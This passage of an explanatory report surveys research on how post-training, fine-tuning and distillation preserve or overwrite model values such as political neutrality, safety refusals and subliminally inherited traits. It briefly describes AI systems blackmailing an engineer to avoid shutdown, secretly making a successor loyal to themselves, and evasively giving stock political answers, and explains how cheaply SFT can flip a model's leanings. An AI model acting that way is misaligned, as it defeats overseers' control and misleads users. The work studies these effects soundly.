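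A model can stop showing a behavior and still retain a trace of it. After the campaign group's training, two-sided answers may be as rare as they were in the base model, but the few that the model gives may still resemble the developer's original examples. The driving force from those examples is then stronger than it was the first time, so retraining on them restores neutrality faster. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

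To test it, they took models whose safety had returned to within half a percentage point of its starting level and retrained them on the original safe answers. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the behavior came back. Even before this retraining, the first round had left a measurable trace. In Gemma-2-2B, after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the tokens of the original safe answers were still about 40 percent more probable, on average, than in the base model. The trace generally grew with the length of the first round, which a simple pull back toward pretraining would not explain.

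Such a trace makes the developer's choice cheaper to restore but doesn't make it last longer. Unwanted behavior leaves a trace too. Models that had learned to give harmful advice and then unlearned it relearned it quickly, so a partisan model that someone has made neutral again may need little training to return to being partisan.

### Reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues' two forces apply only to SFT. For RL, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait visible in the model's answers, the change in its average level $T$ over one training step is

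$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is an answer's score for the trait (1 for a two-sided answer and 0 for a partisan one), and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Suppose half the answers are two-sided. If a step makes each two-sided answer 2 percent more likely and each partisan answer 2 percent less likely, the two-sided share rises by one percentage point.

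Training can change a trait that the reward does not target. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. RL on mathematics or coding could similarly change a model's neutrality if the habits that earn reward also affect its political answers. The equation can't forecast this, however, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model produced by the training step.

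### Predictions for the lifespan of a choice

If elasticity is right, a developer that wants neutrality to last should put it into the pretraining data, for example by adding many two-sided political texts. In this theory, pretraining has an advantage because of its volume of data, and the order of training has no effect. Experiments that introduce values at different stages can test whether order matters too. Huang and colleagues' equation has no variable for the stage at which a behavior was learned, so it gives no reason to prefer pretraining.

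The two accounts also lead to different advice about data. Under elasticity, how well trained behavior holds depends on the size of the alignment set relative to pretraining. Increasing the set from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens would reduce the factor from 1,000 to 100, at considerable expense. Huang and colleagues instead recommend more varied data, which costs far less. Rewriting 10,000 answers of 500 tokens in ten styles requires generating 50 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at the price of the most expensive model on Thinking Machines' list. But their evidence comes from refusals, and neutral political answers already vary more than stock refusals, so the gain may be smaller.

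Researchers have not settled whether deeper alignment reverts faster. Ji and colleagues found that models with more positive training fell faster and ended up lower, whereas Huang and colleagues found a rapid return to baseline at every depth. The simple equation predicts a different pattern, because the factor $s(1-s)$ shrinks as a model approaches perfect neutrality. With unrelated new data and equally narrow answers on both sides, neutrality declines fastest at a score of about 79 percent. At 99 percent, the initial decline is about a seventh as fast as at 90 percent. Very thorough training might therefore delay the start of a decline without making the model more resistant once the decline is under way. These results don't justify assuming that a choice will last longer just because the developer spent longer training it.

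## Experiments with further training: which values are overwritten

Supervised fine-tuning can overwrite even a strong political leaning in a model, while preference training and reinforcement learning, at the settings researchers usually choose, leave more of it in place. Values learned from pretraining text persisted through large amounts of unrelated training in one set of experiments but faded in another. Even training unrelated to values, such as a hospital's fine-tuning on medical text, can change a model's behavior by an amount that is hard to predict.

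### How a model acquires a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances on contested questions changed during post-training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92 percent.

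The experiments started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. Each went through SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca is the synthetic dataset used to train Stanford's early chatbot. Both are meant to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold particular values, but 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples supported the position in question.

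The models' answers soon came to resemble their training data. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. A start-up that fine-tunes a base model on a general chat dataset therefore also gives the model a political stance, even if unintentionally.

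Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets. They used DPO, a simpler variant called SimPO, and PPO, an RL method that first trains a scoring model on the preference pairs. They describe the effect on values as minimal and attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express the same stance and differ in length, tone or style.

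On abortion, immigration and climate change, all three preference-training methods lowered the share of neutral responses by 5 to 24 points when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets. A developer could make a model neutral with SFT and then lose some of that neutrality in a routine round of preference training.

Bhatia and colleagues tested preference training with a clearer signal by having another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other. On immigration, PPO changed Llama-3-3B's share of supportive answers by at most 2 points. The KL term, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, probably kept the change small, since weakening it allowed larger shifts.

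DPO had a much stronger effect. It raised the supportive share by 53 points when the data favored support, a stance the model already took fairly often. When the data favored opposition, which the model rarely expressed, the model shifted only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance. SimPO raised the supportive share by 15 points. DPO mostly amplified a leaning the model already had, so the paper overstates these results when it concludes that preference training can override the values set by SFT if the two answers differ enough.

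SFT also seems to matter most in at least one family of much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports tests of versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received SFT after pretraining but no RL. These versions scored much like the finished products on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other companies' models. The result also doesn't show that Gemini's safety behavior would resist opposing RL, because the later training stages may have contained little that worked against it.

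### Removing a political leaning

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what a campaign group wants to do, which is to replace one set of political answers with another. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question and built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They held back half of the questions to test whether a leaning would spread to topics outside the training.

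The three base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Each went through five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The agreement score measures the resulting leaning:

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and $n_2$ is the same count for the second group. A model that gives the Democratic answer to 70 questions, the Republican answer to 25 and some other answer to 5 scores 70/95, or 0.74. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's majority answer equally often.

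The models usually became more one-sided than their training data. After SFT on the party questions, their scores were on average 14 to 17 points more extreme than the training mixture. The leaning also spread, though more weakly, to the questions that Liu and colleagues had held back, so a campaign group would not need to write examples for every topic it cares about.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove these leanings. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of SFT could balance all of them. Their scores crossed 0.5 when 40 to 60 percent of the new answers were Democratic, even for the version that started at 0.00.

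DPO preserved much more of the original leaning. Models trained on a balanced set stayed close to where they had started, and an extreme leaning disappeared only if a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party. In sequences that included GRPO, some models could not reach 0.5 with any mixture. The table shows how many of the 11 starting leanings were impossible to balance in the final stage.

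| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

GRPO is probably weak because it gets no training signal when all the answers to a prompt score the same. The models in this experiment wrote eight answers to each prompt, so if a model gives the Democratic answer 1 percent of the time, all eight will be non-Democratic about 92 percent of the time. DPO doesn't need the model to produce the opposing answer, because the training data already contains it. But DPO tends to make a model more confident, which can make its answers vary even less in a later GRPO stage.

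The settings also explain part of the difference between methods. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. DPO and GRPO usually use lower rates, but a campaign group could raise them. The three-stage models had also been through two rounds of training on the original leaning before the final stage, which was meant to remove it, so that stage had more training to undo.

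Resistance to DPO and GRPO does little to protect the neutral model, because the group would probably choose SFT anyway. SFT is simple and cheap, and it overwrites values most effectively. The resistance matters more to someone who wants to correct a model's slant with a round of preference training and assumes that balanced data will be enough.

### Leanings that a later stage has changed

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily further training changes them. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers, then testing them on questions that were not in those examples. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the opposing party's majority answer, out of those that had matched the majority answer of the party the model leaned toward.

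| Leaning after the first stage | Leaning after the last stage | Flip rate, two stages | Flip rate, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Republican | Balanced | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Democratic | Balanced | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.35 | 0.62 |

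Models that leaned the same way throughout kept about three quarters of their answers, while those that started Republican and ended up balanced or Democratic after three stages kept less than a fifth. If a company downloads a partisan model and retrains it to be balanced, someone else may be able to make it partisan again with a few dozen examples.

The pattern is uneven, however. Models that started Democratic and ended up balanced after three stages flipped only 26 percent of the time, no more often than the consistently partisan ones. After two stages, the differences were small in every case. The highest figures therefore show a risk rather than a typical result.

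Another test showed that the first leaning was often still in the weights. Liu and colleagues took two-stage models in which the second stage had reversed the first, then halved the changes the second stage had made to the weights. Between 48 and 59 percent of the affected answers went back to the first party's position. This fits the evidence from safety training that a behavior can leave a trace after the model stops showing it.

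These balanced models are still not neutral in the sense of OpenAI's Model Spec. They had to pick a numbered option for every question, so a model with a score of 0.5 took sides without consistently favoring one party. The experiment measures how easily training can change a leaning, not how long a model will keep explaining both sides when a user asks for its opinion. Bhatia and colleagues tested something closer to the latter.

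### Values from pretraining text

Elasticity implies that a value should last if enough of the pretraining text teaches it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text has a lasting effect. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. Training one from scratch cost about $35,000.

One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well. The models were tested on thousands of short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers'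 goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 35 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 31 |
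| Documents about bad behavior added | 51 | 27 |
| Documents about good behavior added | 9 | 13 |

Post-training shrank the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 36 points to 22, so about 60 percent of it survived. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap after post-training was about 25 points. The effect of the bad examples did not survive, and the model with those examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because earlier descriptions of the bad behavior made it easier for post-training to suppress.

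This post-training was not meant to overwrite what the models had learned. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The result is therefore more relevant to the hospital, whose training data has little to do with politics, than to the campaign group.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished models on unrelated data, 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them, with no sign of the return toward pretraining that elasticity predicts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice or risky financial tips. All four models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the good examples in pretraining gave no consistent protection.

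The timing of the documents mattered too. In another version, synthetic documents appeared only in a final stage that made up about 1 percent of base training, and half of that stage's text described good behavior. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout. This is hard to explain if only the amount of data matters. It also means that a developer, or anyone else with the weights, could add a value to an existing base model without starting again.

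OpenAI had less success with the same documents. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about bad behavior made a model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but that this effect tended to disappear after reasoning post-training. In more realistic tests of chat and autonomous work, training on the good rather than the bad documents made little difference. Frontier developers now routinely train their models to reason, which Tice and colleagues did not do, so OpenAI's result casts doubt on how much pretraining text would matter in a frontier model.

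### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Anthropic has found more lasting effects in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent.

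Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its values and ethical reasoning. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples. A different dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, did as well with 28 times less text. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate was 19 percent when Claude did not rewrite the answers to fit its constitution before training.

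The advice dataset also improved behavior on a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test transferred less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Others will use a released model in ways its developer never thought of, and a behavioral choice has to hold up in those uses too. A model that learned neutrality only from questions such as "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" might answer those evenly and still write a slanted lesson plan about taxation. Evidence from Claude suggests that explaining why neutrality matters might help a model stay neutral in new tasks, though these experiments did not test political neutrality.

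Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that what the model learns in safety training is partly tied to the character of Claude, and that without that character the model falls back on the depictions of AI in its pretraining text. If open-weight models work the same way, a company could weaken a behavior just by renaming the assistant.

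Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a further experiment with smaller Claude models, the improvement from such documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmless behavior. Because that RL pushed in the same direction as the documents, the experiment doesn't show that the improvement would survive training by someone who wanted the opposite.

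### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all experimental attempts to reverse a value used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many. Values could be easier or harder to reverse in larger models. In the elasticity experiments, larger models lost trained behavior faster, but the range of sizes tested was narrow.

Frontier models also go through far more post-training. The models in the survey experiments learned their politics from a few thousand paraphrased questions, so 40 examples are a relatively large number. A commercial chat model may have learned neutrality from many more examples, in many more forms. Liu and colleagues confirmed that finished chat models, like base models, become more one-sided than the data they are trained on, but did not test whether 40 examples would reverse the political behavior that a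 commercial developer had trained into a model.

Survey questions measure only part of how a model handles politics. A frontier model may also summarize a news story, draft a speech or search the web for evidence on immigration, and its slant can show in what it leaves out. Frontier models also usually reason before they answer. When Liu and colleagues had their models do this, the models amplified the imbalance in their training data less, but they still learned a political leaning from it.

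The tests on Gemini and Claude involve large commercial models, but the companies that own the models ran these tests to improve safety behavior, not to remove it, and the tests did not cover politics. SFT changed the politics of every small model tested, so it is reasonable to expect it to change a frontier model's politics too. How many examples that would take is much less certain.

### Loss through ordinary fine-tuning

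The hospital does not want to change the model's politics, but fine-tuning can have side effects. *SafeTune* (2026) measured how often chat models refused harmful requests before and after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. It tested 16 combinations of model and subject, using four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and data on mathematics, code, medicine, law and general instructions.

Changes in refusal behavior were common, but they depended on the model as well as the subject. The study therefore recommends testing every fine-tuned model instead of guessing from the kind of data it was trained on. A hospital can't conclude that its model is safe just because another hospital trained a different one on similar notes without trouble.

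*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found that training on medical data raised scores on a medical exam, but it lowered scores on a truthfulness test under every standard method of choosing the training examples. Scores on a bias test fell under two of those methods. In a separate experiment, training on code made a model better at Python but more inclined toward stereotypes.

In the medical case, most of the examples that improved the exam score also affected the model's behavior on the other tests, so the harmful ones were hard to leave out. The study's proposed selection method did much less damage but gave up some medical accuracy. In one of the four settings, however, fine-tuning improved the behavior the researchers were trying to protect.

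These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose models kept their behavior through a long round of training on code and multiple-choice questions. The difference may come from which behavior each team measured or from the training data. Neither *SafeTune* nor *SAFE-DRIFT* tested political neutrality, so the hospital would have to test its own model on political questions before and after fine-tuning.

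### Restoring a behavior from the original model

Thinking Machines showed that a company can repair some of this damage without starting again. It wanted an assistant that could answer questions about its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on them. It then tested how well the model answered such questions and followed instructions, such as a request for a particular format.

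| Version of Qwen3-8B | Knowledge of the documents (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70 percent documents, 30 percent chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 version after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's instruction-following score by almost half. Mixing in ordinary chat prompts, with answers that Qwen3-8B itself had written, prevented most of the loss, but the score still fell with every mixture, even one made up entirely of chat. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and its instruction following still weakened.

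A model can get worse by imitating its own answers. According to Thinking Machines, this happens because any batch of answers is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's usual behavior. Each training step moves the model a little toward that sample. The later examples then come from a slightly different, earlier version of the model, and the errors add up.

To restore the behavior, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Instruction following rose from 79 to 83 percent, recovering four of the six lost points. The model retained its knowledge of the documents, and its score on them rose by five points.

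The company reports this repair only for the version that had lost six points, not the one that had lost 40. A badly damaged model may be harder to fix, because it may no longer show enough of the behavior for training to reinforce.

The hospital could do the same using political questions as prompts, but it would first have to notice that the model's neutrality had weakened. Thinking Machines knew what to repair because it had tested instruction following from the start, but a hospital that checks only medical accuracy would have no reason to test for political neutrality.

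## Experiments with distillation: which traits pass to the next model

When a start-up trains a student model on a neutral teacher model's answers to mathematics questions, the student may also pick up some of the teacher's political behavior. In one experiment of this kind, students inherited only a small part of their teachers' leanings. A trait can pass much more strongly when teacher and student start from the same weights, or when a few dozen training examples show the behavior itself.

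### Opinions passed on through ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues tested distillation with teacher models whose opinions they had set themselves. They trained pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models on survey answers so that one model in each pair agreed mostly with one group, such as Democrats, and the other mostly with the opposing group. They made pairs for party, education and religion, using each of their five training sequences.

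Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three public datasets, none of which asks for opinions. WinoGrande tests common sense with two numbered options, MMLU tests knowledge with four lettered options, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems that need a written solution. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller base models on these answers, right or wrong, and measured the result with a preference gap:

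$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \mathrm{Agr}(\mathcal{S}^{+}) - \mathrm{Agr}(\mathcal{S}^{-})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}^{+}$ is the student of the teacher that favors the first group, $\mathcal{S}^{-}$ is the student of the opposing teacher, and $\mathrm{Agr}$ is the same agreement score as in the survey experiments. If the first student scores 0.52 and the second 0.48, the gap is 4 points. The table shows the average gaps for survey questions that the teachers' training covered and for those it did not.

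| Models | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On covered questions, the students reproduced between 2 and 9 percent of the gap between their teachers. The average gap was positive for every dataset, student model, training sequence and pair of groups, but individual students did not necessarily lean toward their teachers. In the survey experiments, changing only the random seed typically moved a model's agreement score by 1 to 8 points, so a 4-point gap between two students could easily be chance. The averages are less likely to be due to chance, at least for the OLMo and Llama students, because each average covers 45 pairs.

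Some of the gap may come from a habit of choosing options by their number, regardless of opinion. The survey questions had numbered options, and so did WinoGrande. Option 1 was correct on 51 percent of the WinoGrande questions, but the teachers chose it from 13 to 95 percent of the time. A student that copies a habit of choosing high numbers will also choose higher-numbered survey answers, which can look like a change of opinion. In a separate test of models trained on the surveys, reversing the order of the options usually reversed the leaning. A number habit can't easily explain why a gap also appeared after training on MMLU, which has lettered options, or on GSM8K, which has written solutions.

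No start-up would choose these teachers, because they were trained only on opinions and their answers lowered the Qwen students' mathematics score from 69 to 30 percent on average. A real distillation would use a stronger teacher and probably far more data, which could make the inherited leaning larger or smaller. The experiment also provides only indirect evidence about neutrality, because it compared students whose teachers took opposite sides and did not test whether a student learns to explain both sides from a neutral teacher.

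### Subliminal learning

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out badly formatted outputs and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy developed a preference for owls. Code and written reasoning could also carry a trait.

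*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect in these experiments required the teacher and student to share a base model or already behave alike. A start-up that fine-tunes a copy of the neutral model's base would meet this condition, but one that trains a base model from scratch probably would not.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same $J$. If a small training step reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, it changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where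 $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on numbers also moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but it applies only to small steps and doesn't give the size of the effect. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

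### Decay over ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether such a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples to prefer owls, then had each copy write 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the outputs made up of digits and punctuation and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on them. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and the process continued to the tenth generation. At every generation, they asked the model to choose an animal 60 times and counted the answers that mentioned owls.

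The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, with individual lineages at 18, 20 and 25 percent in the tenth. Untreated Qwen did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

The first step cost far more than any later one, perhaps because it was also where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. For the nine later steps, the average share of the trait that survived each step is

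$$r = \left(\frac{0.211}{0.556}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.898$$

Each step therefore removed about 10 percent of the remaining trait. At that rate, the trait halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.898 \approx 6.4$ steps.

The losses slowed over time, however. They averaged about 14 percent a step up to the fifth generation and 7 percent after that, which would lengthen the halving time from fewer than five steps to between nine and ten. A curve that levels off at 23 percent fits the data somewhat better than one that declines steadily to zero, but ten noisy points are too few to show which is right. By the twentieth generation, the rate would be 7 percent if it fell by a steady 10 percent a step, but 23 percent if it leveled off.

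These lineages were also favorable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because most of the teachers' outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers, so the filter left little to train on and the trait never reached the students. A company's routine data cleaning could block a trait in the same way, without anyone noticing.

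Every generation also started from the same Qwen weights, so the experiments did not cover the move to a new base model that developers make from time to time. The halving time of about six steps therefore applies to repeated distillation within one family of weights, not to successive commercial models.

### A trait that depends on the system prompt

Qwen2.5's default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. Vo and colleagues trained and tested their students with this prompt. When they removed it for testing, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. When they replaced it with one that called the model ChatGPT, the students mentioned owls in 3 of 180. The original teachers, which had learned from text about owls, still mentioned them in 75 to 87 percent of answers without the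 prompt.

The trait was still measurable inside the students. Vo and colleagues recorded each student's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and subtracted those of untreated Qwen. They then measured how far this difference extended in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers. With the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students retained a little under 60 percent of the teachers' shift. Without the prompt, the students' shift fell to about 30 percent of its size with the prompt, but it remained positive on every test question.

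The remaining shift could still produce the behavior. Vo and colleagues took the average shift in a tenth-generation student's activations, measured with the default prompt, and added it to the activations of untreated Qwen. With no system prompt, Qwen then mentioned owls in 19 percent of answers, averaged over the three lineages, although the students themselves never mentioned owls in that setting.

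The simplest explanation is that training tied the preference to the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Most of the animal preference remained when they turned on a student's LoRA adapter only while the model processed that word. The preference almost disappeared when they turned the adapter off at that word and left it on everywhere else. Anthropic's safety training of Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar dependence on the name Claude.

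Companies that build products on a model often write their own system prompts. An inherited trait that depends on the original prompt could disappear from a company's product but remain in copies that still use that prompt. A tester who tried only one prompt could easily be wrong about whether a student model had inherited its teacher's behavior.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA adapter sets its size and limits how complex a change it can learn. They trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, and found that the effect peaked at a middle rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before this training. The students mentioned them in 9 percent at rank 4, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for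 cats and rank 64 for owls, and a preference for dolphins did not pass to the students at any rank. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the effect disappeared.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no effect with full fine-tuning but explain it differently. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to push its behavior toward some trait. They argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector by imitating the teacher's numbers.

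To test this account, researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, but left the instruction in place. Students trained on those numbers showed almost no preference. In students that had already been trained, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the preference, but not all. The account also predicts which traits will pass. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change Qwen's stated preferences, and preferences for those animals did not pass to students.

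This account can also explain why traits rarely pass between different models. The vector changes a model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. They suggest that full fine-tuning still passes on the vector, but too weakly to change behavior noticeably.

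The two teams also disagree on some facts. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Blank and colleagues report it in the same family. Their shared finding about full fine-tuning matters more to how long a choice lasts than the explanation does. People who make cheap derivatives often use LoRA, so they could pass on traits subliminally. A company that trains all of a student model's weights probably would not, at least when the training data is numbers. This is not certain for closed models, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI has not published.

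Liu and colleagues' student models fit neither account neatly. They were trained with LoRA, so their small leanings might also disappear with full fine-tuning. But two of the three student models came from a different family than their teachers, and the OLMo students inherited more than the Llama students did. One possible reason is that training on ordinary tasks transfers more of a trait between models than training on random numbers does. Vo and colleagues cite a study in which natural-language text passed a trait between models with different architectures.

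### DeepSeek-R1's political refusals

DeepSeek-R1 is a much less artificial case. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, and users soon found that it would not properly answer many questions about Chinese politics. The behavior was in the weights, so it also appeared in copies people ran on their own computers.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) measured how often R1 avoided questions on 96 sensitive topics, with 30 questions per topic. R1 avoided every question on 66 topics, and two thirds of the questions on the least affected topic, the Great Leap Forward. It rarely refused outright. Instead, it usually skipped its normal reasoning and gave a stock answer praising the Chinese government's position.

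The researchers also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided answering but that three American models did not flag as harmful. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in developing R1, avoided only 13 percent of them. This suggests that much of R1's avoidance came from its own post-training.

Another audit found much lower rates. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. R1 returned an error or a blank for 1.9 percent. For about another 11 percent, its answer used none of the question's key terms, although its reasoning had used at least one. Under this test, a stock answer about Taiwan counts as a response if it mentions Taiwan, which probably explains much of the difference.

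DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 avoided. The avoidance, almost total in R1, nearly disappeared in the distilled models. Each avoided only about 15 to 30 of the prompts (0.15 to 0.30 percent), mostly ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

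The probable reason is that the distillation data contained few examples of the behavior. To test how easily the behavior could pass to a student model, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public set of 1,000 distillation examples, adding a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, about 3 percent of the data, the student avoided answering 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to avoid questions on other sensitive Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little.

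Simple behavior passed most easily to the next model. Training on ten of R1's stock answers led the model to avoid 82 percent of the Taiwan questions, and training on ten copies of one fixed refusal led it to avoid 98.5 percent. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a uniform refusal may also be easier to lose.

For the start-up, the contents of the training data probably matter more than which model is the teacher. A student trained only on the neutral model's mathematics answers will probably not become neutral. General chat data with a few dozen political questions could be enough to make it neutral, although a balanced answer is harder to copy than a stock refusal.

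Naseh and colleagues looked only for refusals and stock answers, so their test would have missed a distilled model that answered every question but slanted its answers by leaving out facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. Qiu and colleagues warn that products built on R1 could inherit such omissions without their users knowing.

### R1 1776

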